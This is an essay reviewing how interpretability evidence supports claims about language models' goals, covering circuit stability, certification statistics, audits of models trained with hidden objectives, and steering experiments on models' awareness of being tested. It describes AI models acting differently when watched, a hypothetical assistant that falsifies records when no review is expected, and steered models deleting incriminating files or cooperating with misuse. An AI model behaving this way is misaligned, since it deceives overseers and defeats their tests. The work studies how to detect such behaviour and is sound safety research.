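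They drew new datasets from the original prompts, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections would share about 72. The average was 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones, though the paraphrasing average leaves out one task. The circuits from the redrawn datasets also disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so part of the instability may come from searches that failed to find a working circuit.

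Méloux and colleagues searched for a circuit for the greater-than task in one Llama model, using the same data with seven different search settings. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, but one of those six had an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit. An analyst could have chosen either of these two circuits and reported nearly the same score.

The European Union's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts would file the same statement. He varied seven choices in an analysis of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, including the search method, the ablation, the score and the prompts, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then wrote a short statement for each circuit,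 giving its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers.

Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit in early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the total, and the next, a small circuit in late layers, for 28.5%. The score was the most influential choice, but holding it constant reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, pairs still differed on the layers 27.1% of the time.

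I think the 73.2% exaggerates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small got about 51% of examples right, about as many as guessing between the two names would, so few researchers would publish them. More than half of the surviving combinations also used the same score, because most circuits tested with the other scores failed. The 27.1% is a better guide to how often the choice of settings changes where the behaviour seems to happen, although it too comes from one model and one task.

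### Making the test harder to steer

The simplest protection is to keep some prompts out of the analysis, and these should differ from the original ones in more than their nouns. Birardi and Paulo developed their grouping method on US capitals, then applied it unchanged to three other kinds of question. Swaps succeeded for 77.8% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% of products and company founders, and 18.9% of paintings and painters' first names. These rates still depend on a search over combinations and strengths, but they show that success on capitals poorly predicted success elsewhere. An analyst who revises an account after seeing such results needs new prompts for the next test.

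Writing down the prediction in advance limits the search for favourable settings. The plan for an intervention test should name the prompts, the part to change, the layer, the strength, the score, the result that would count as failure, and what the rival accounts predict. Mahale published his plan and pass marks before the main run, wrote two versions of the abstract for opposite outcomes, and kept a dated record of every departure from the plan.

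A comparison with random circuits shows whether a result is better than chance, as in the work on untrained networks, but circuit size can distort it. Mahale first compared his circuits with random ones in the same mix of sizes, and the random ones appeared more consistent, disagreeing 67.7% of the time. But random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component, so they all produced the same statement. Within each size, random circuits disagreed about the layers 38.2% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the real ones.

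A separate tester can help with all of this. The tester should receive the account without the examples it was based on, and should be rewarded for finding cases where it fails. Using a second language model may not be enough, because it can share the first one's knowledge and blind spots. For example, Claude and GPT-5 had both memorised the indirect-object circuit, although they come from different companies.

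### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Even with everything else fixed, an experimenter can still choose when to stop. Checking the average after every run and stopping at a good moment is another way of trying until something works. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a procedure whose conclusion remains valid whenever the experimenter stops, a property known as being *anytime-valid*. It works as follows:

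1. State which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and how often the test should draw each.
2. Choose a score between 0 and 1 for each run, a pass mark for the average score, and an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%.
3. Draw an input and an intervention at random, run the network and record the score.
4. Calculate a range for the true average, using a formula that allows for repeated checking.
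5. Certify the claim if the whole range is above the pass mark. Otherwise return to step 3, or stop without a certificate when the budget runs out.

An ordinary 95% interval allows a 5% risk at each look, and those risks accumulate. The simplest remedy is to divide the total risk δ among all possible looks. The n-th look gets

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ however long the test runs. The range then extends on either side of the observed average by

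b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n) / 2n)

After 2,000 runs with δ = 0.05, this width is 0.070. A single check planned in advance would give 0.030, so allowing checks at any time more than doubles the width.

Asiaee gets much narrower ranges from a method based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true average is higher than a candidate value m. Each score B multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So if the money reaches 20 units, the experimenter can reject m with at most a 5% risk of error.

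For example, suppose every score is 0.972 and m is 0.90. At the largest bet allowed, λ = 0.5, each run multiplies the money by 1.036, which takes it past 20 after 85 runs. In a real test with an average of 0.972, where scores varied and the bets had to adapt, Asiaee needed 102 runs to certify an average of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 using the simpler formula.

The procedure can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If a kind of intervention makes up 1% of the stated mix but 10% of the sample, each of its scores counts for a tenth as much, so the average still reflects the stated mix. In Asiaee's experiments this did not clearly help. Sampling that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 runs to show that a poor simplification of a network fell short of a pass mark, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. It took 3,800 runs to certify a good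 one, compared with 1,217.

The guarantee covers repeated looks at one claim, but not tests of several claims. An experimenter who tests twenty accounts and reports the best has to divide the 5% risk among them, leaving 0.25% each. The gambler then needs 400 units instead of 20. In the example with constant scores, this correction only doubles the number of runs, from 85 to 170. It requires a record of all the tries, including those before the formal test.

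A certificate also depends on the mix of interventions in step 1. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits by swapping internal values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, one version agreed with the original 99% of the time and earned a certificate for 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, its agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified versions earned that certificate. The experimenter has to state the mix, but readers have to decide whether it is demanding enough.

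The score can also hide problems. In the tests on GPT-2 small, it was the share of the right name's lead that a circuit restored, capped at 100%. A circuit would therefore get a perfect score even if it favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does, as the published indirect-object circuit did in one of Miller and colleagues' tests.

The certificate also cannot show which circuit is the right one. Asiaee tested five circuits for the indirect-object task, ranging from 3 to 13 heads. After 102 to 118 runs, each was certified as restoring at least 90% of the lead.

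## From a passed test to a claim about a model's goals

A certificate can show that a circuit meets its pass mark under stated interventions. People who study AI safety usually want to know something further: what a model is aiming at, and so what it would do in situations that nobody has tried. Imagine an AI assistant that keeps a company's records and refuses requests to falsify them. An analyst could make three claims about it, each reaching further than the last:

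- "This feature changes this answer." Suppressing one feature makes the assistant agree to falsify a particular invoice.
- "This mechanism produces this behaviour." Over a stated range of requests, the feature detects that an edit would make a record false, and other parts turn that signal into a refusal.
- "The model is aiming at accurate records."

One steering run with a suitable control can show that a feature changes an answer. To show that a mechanism produces the behaviour, the analyst also needs evidence that the network uses the feature when nobody intervenes, that the account omits nothing important, and that it holds across the stated range.

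The claim about aims is a *goal-level claim* because it implies how the model would act in untested situations. An assistant that aims to keep accurate records should refuse to falsify them even when nobody reads its logs, resist kinds of falsification it has never met, and perhaps point out an error that no one asked about. None of these predictions follow from a diagram of how it refuses to alter invoices.

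### The argument, premise by premise

An argument from a passed test to a goal-level claim needs four premises:

1. The account passed the test.
2. Wrong accounts seldom pass this test.
3. If the account is right, the goal-level claim follows.
4. The same mechanism operates in situations that nobody has tested.

Whether an account passed the test depends on the score, the pass mark, the strength of the intervention and the number of unreported tries. An experimenter can best secure the premise that it passed by fixing these choices in advance and certifying the score.

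The premise that wrong accounts seldom pass is false for many common tests. A wrong label passes if it matches the right one on the test inputs, and a patch can produce the predicted effect by a route that the network never uses. The best defence is to test a more demanding prediction. If a test requires a specific new outcome, as Birardi and Paulo's swaps of capitals did, uses new kinds of input, and includes rival features as controls, false passes can be rare enough for the premise to hold for that test.

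To get from a circuit account to a claim about a model's goals, researchers have to redescribe the mechanism in psychological terms. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English and back. The researchers edited a description of a model's internal state so that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded. They translated both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference, which changed its choices. They took this as evidence that the model held a belief before choosing. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might instead represent the task instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since steering either of those would change the choices in the same way.

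One can defend this premise by defining a goal by the role it plays in choosing actions. Suppose an account showed that the assistant predicts the result of each available action, scores each result by how accurate it leaves the records, and picks the action with the highest score. The assistant would then have accurate records as a goal in every sense that matters for predicting its behavior. An experimenter could test the account by changing which action leads to accurate records and checking whether the assistant switches actions. But the published circuits for completing names, adding numbers and closing quotation marks contain no such comparison of outcomes, so passing a test on them provides little evidence about goals.

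The premise about untested situations also has a reasonable defence. A model's weights stay the same across situations, training may favour reusing existing machinery, and success on new kinds of input is evidence of generality. However, the same weights can carry out different computations on different inputs. For example, Birardi and Paulo's swaps worked far better for some kinds of question than for others. The situations that matter most for safety also tend to be rare and unlike the tests, and some models can recognise a test.

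### What a pass does to the odds

The earlier calculation started from a 59% chance that an account is right and assumed that a right account always passes. Noise or compensation can make a right account fail, but if it still passes 95% of the time, the results barely change. A pass then raises the chance that the account is right to 93% if wrong accounts pass 10% of the time, and to 73% if they pass half the time.

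A single pass rate for all wrong accounts hides the difference between wrong accounts that usually fail and rivals that make the same predictions as the right account. Suppose one such rival has a 10% chance of being true, and the other wrong accounts share the remaining 31% and each pass a tenth of the time. A pass changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Before | After one pass | After many passes |
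|---|---|---|---|
| Right account | 59% | 82% | 86% |
| Rival with the same predictions | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Other wrong accounts | 31% | 5% | 0% |

The right account is 5.9 times as likely as the rival in every column. More tests of the same kind can rule out the other wrong accounts, but confidence in the right account cannot rise above 0.59 / 0.69, or about 86%, without a test for which it and the rival predict different results.

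Even strong confidence in a circuit account gives weaker support to a claim about the model's goals, because the inference adds steps that could fail. This example starts with the 0.93 probability that the account is right and uses invented figures for the other steps. If a right account has an 80% chance of implying the goal-level claim, and the mechanism then has an 80% chance of operating in the untested situations, all three hold with probability 0.93 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.60. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because each 80% figure assumes that the earlier steps hold. The goal-level claim could also be true for other reasons, so 0.60 is a floor rather than an estimate.

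Random sampling gives a firmer result about behaviour. Suppose an experimenter decides in advance to draw 300 test cases at random, and the model behaves as predicted in all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Asiaee notes that this kind of exact calculation is possible when each run simply passes or fails. The general formula for scores between 0 and 1 would give a looser limit of about 7%.

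The 1% limit applies to the distribution the test cases were drawn from. If no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in use is below about 10%. If some situations never appear in the test, the result sets no limit on failures in those situations.

A limit of 1% also does little to rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves on one input in 10,000 would pass all 300 random cases 97% of the time. At a million requests a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, the experimenter would need about 30,000 cases.

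### Two assistants with the same test results

Imagine two versions of the record-keeping assistant. Both have a feature that is active when an edit would make a record false, and another that is active when someone will review the log. The first assistant refuses every false edit. The second refuses only when both features are active. When no review is coming, it falsifies records to make its own performance look better.

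The testers read every log, so the review feature is always active during testing.

| Situation | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| False edit, log reviewed | refuses | refuses |
| False edit, log reviewed, falsehood feature suppressed | makes the edit | makes the edit |
| Correct edit, log reviewed, falsehood feature amplified | refuses | refuses |
| False edit that flatters the assistant, no review | refuses | makes the edit |

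The test covers only the first three rows, and the two assistants give the same outputs on those. An account of the first assistant's mechanism, in which the falsehood feature leads to refusal, passes every trial on the second. Drawing 300 random cases doesn't help, because all of them include a review. Replacing the review feature's activation with its average or its value on another test input doesn't help either, because the activation is the same on every test input.

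Setting the review feature to zero would distinguish the second assistant from the first, as would a test case in which no review is expected. But the analyst would first have to suspect that review matters, and nothing in the account suggests that it does. If the analyst thought the first assistant was three times as likely as the second before the original test, the odds are still three to one afterwards.

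### Audits of planted objectives

To test how well a method finds a model's goals, researchers need models whose goals they already know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams that had not been told about this goal found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

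This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much the interventions contributed, because the audit also used methods that don't intervene on the network's internals, such as prompting the model to write the user's next message. According to Šekrst and Geld, an auditing agent that read English descriptions of this model's activations later found the root cause without seeing the training data. Auditors with earlier tools had not managed to do this.

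*AuditBench* measures the contribution of each tool directly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

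With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it a tool that steered the model towards honesty lowered this to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. An auditor who already suspected a particular motive could easily mistake such a confession for confirmation. Another steering tool, based on the difference between prompts that do and don't draw out confessions, beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

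The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On average, five tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. The best tool overall, which succeeded 58% of the time, worked from outside the network by having a second model write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

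*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new honesty steering tool on the models trained from written descriptions. The agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs with the tool, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The paper attributes the improvement to both a new set of examples for finding the honesty direction and a new way of applying that direction. The poor result in *AuditBench* was therefore partly due to the particular steering tool it used.

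In these audits, steering was mainly a way to generate guesses about the hidden behaviour. To verify a claim about a model's goals, the agent would also have to tell which guess was right. A successful run could include nine wrong guesses, so the success rate doesn't show whether the agent could do this.

Finding a feature for the subject of an objective also doesn't show that the model has that objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of two models with planted objectives, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The method compared transcripts in which the model pursued the objective with control transcripts, and ranked features by the difference in their activation. The texts that most activated the top-ranked features mentioned the dessert by name. This shows that the method can find what a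 model is talking about, but a feature for the dessert could be just as active in a model that was quoting an advertisement. The method also started from transcripts in which the objective was already visible.

In all these audits, researchers implant the behaviours by narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would also help with those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that implanted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the network. With a commercial model, there is also no list of known behaviours to check an audit's findings against.

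### Steering and awareness of being tested

AI companies already use steering as evidence about why their models behave well. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the report published with that model, describes 100 "honeypot" scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it said the situation looked like a test, which left open whether it would behave as well if it didn't recognise the test.

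The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this recognition. Ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts in which only one prompt described a test or a fictional situation. The researchers suppressed one direction at a time and ran the scenarios again.

Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to take misaligned actions, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

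The control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of this size would cause misbehaviour. This matters because the researchers had tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. The control matches the four directions taken from paired prompts less closely, because the researchers set the strengths of those directions separately.

So the experiment shows that changing certain features changes how the model acts in these scenarios, though the effect varied between them. In a 50-prompt test of research sabotage, misaligned actions rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in a test involving financial crimes they stayed at zero.

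There is weaker evidence that the same features matter when nobody intervenes. Anthropic examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activations of four of the features were slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. Recognising a test may therefore be part of the normal mechanism, but it explains only a small share of the variation in behaviour.

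The experiment shows even less about the model's motives. A model might misbehave more when it stops noticing the test because it hides bad intentions while someone is watching, because anything that looks like a test reminds it of its principles, or because it becomes less suspicious and follows harmful instructions more readily. The steering directions might also carry some information about ethics, though Anthropic considers this unlikely from their labels. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, so steering may have impaired its reasoning.

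In longer conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not start pursuing aims of its own, which counts somewhat against a concealed goal. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that "sophisticated strategic deception is not needed to account for it".

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an online review of a proposal for more practical interpretability research, goes further. It describes the model as "showing a pseudo-safe status to bypass the audit" and compares it to people who lie for gain. It also calls 8% a more realistic rate of misalignment. But 8% was close to the highest rate across 14 directions in artificial scenarios, so it is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

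Even the label "awareness of being tested" goes beyond the evidence. Šekrst and Geld point out, about a similar experiment, that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark format would respond to steering just as a belief about being tested would. A useful experiment would separate these possibilities, for example by comparing a realistic prompt that openly announces a test with an artificial one that doesn't.

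Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 with a better control. The random directions, like the test-related ones, came from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at the station and one about it leaving. Suppressing one of the four test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. Suppressing the other three or the random directions had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed close to zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

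Anthropic offers two interpretations of the steering result. The model might help with harmful requests more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would run the same check in real use and behave just as well. The result fits both interpretations, but only the first predicts that the model behaves worse in real use.

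The near-zero rates also can't show how the model would act if it had no idea that it was in a test, because the steering didn't fully work. Steering almost eliminated explicit remarks about tests, but when Anthropic used another model to interpret activations from the blackmail scenario, signs of unspoken test awareness were still fairly common.

There is similar evidence for later models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the same kind of steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, says that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Such awareness would not establish what the model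 is aiming at. A model could represent an action as forbidden and still take it for the user's sake, for its own, or because the representation has little influence on its choice.

### Proofs that cover every input

Sampling leaves some inputs untested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small networks to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

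They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLPs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The explanation is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

A proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights of this design, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the network on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. An explanation makes it possible to check fewer cases:

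| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check each one | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

Splitting the network into paths reduces the work by a factor of about four million. This relies on a proof that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the larger set of sequences built from them. Using the full explanation reduces the work by another factor of about 16, but the guarantee drops to 70.2%. Other versions of the proofs that required the least work guaranteed almost nothing.

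The guarantee drops because the proof by Gross and colleagues assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would do the most harm. Mean ablation and causal scrubbing fill in average or randomly drawn values instead. Under the worst-case assumption, a wrong explanation produces a guarantee that is weak but still true. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee tended to be stronger in networks that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long, so its strength can help to grade an explanation.

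A strong guarantee counts in favour of an explanation when it comes from a short proof. The guarantee alone is not enough, because running the model on every input gives the strongest guarantee with no explanation at all.

The method is also hard to scale because it assumes the worst case. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't use any information about their signs has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suggest looking for arguments about typical errors instead, which would give up some certainty.

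*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites studies led by Wu in 2024 and Jaburi in 2025 that developed compact proofs further. It recommends them for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a network, however the analyst found it. But the networks in Gross and colleagues' study were far simpler than a language model and had no MLPs.

These proofs bound accuracy rather than goals. In principle, a proof could cover anything that someone can specify mathematically. A proof that the record-keeping assistant never makes a false edit on any input would rule out the second imagined assistant. But someone would first have to define a false edit mathematically, and then find a proof short enough to carry out.

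### One layer of evidence among several

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers are unlikely to detect deception reliably with interpretability alone, because they can't rule out that their tools have missed something. Testing behaviour is not reliable either, since a deceptive model could behave well in tests. He therefore sees interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several, useful because it can catch problems that the others miss. This fits with Shlegeris's proposal to judge interpretability by its use in practical tasks.

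Barez and colleagues take a similar position. They warn that behavioural safety measures can fail against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, but they treat mechanistic analysis as one method among many.

The strength of this position depends on whether the layers fail in different cases. Suppose a behavioural test and an intervention test each miss a dangerous goal 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If they always fail together, both miss it 30% of the time, and the second test increases confidence without improving detection.

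Behavioural and intervention tests are likely to miss some of the same goals. The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used many of the same artificial scenarios as the behavioural tests, so both could miss a goal that those scenarios never bring out. In the example of the two assistants, every behavioural and intervention test included a review of the log. Training data is a different kind of evidence and could fail in different cases. Inspecting it might have revealed that nobody had ever penalised unreviewed false edits.

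Adding a layer of evidence can also make the other layers less effective. In *AuditBench*, the honesty-steering tool led the agent to pursue false confessions, even though the agent could still use every ordinary method. A team that combines several kinds of evidence needs to know how often each one gives false alarms and how often it misses something.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was most useful as a check on the behavioural results. It showed that a score of zero misaligned actions depended partly on features related to tests and fiction, though it did not settle what the model's motives were. Anthropic responded by calling for more realistic evaluations, a recommendation that holds whichever explanation of those motives is right.
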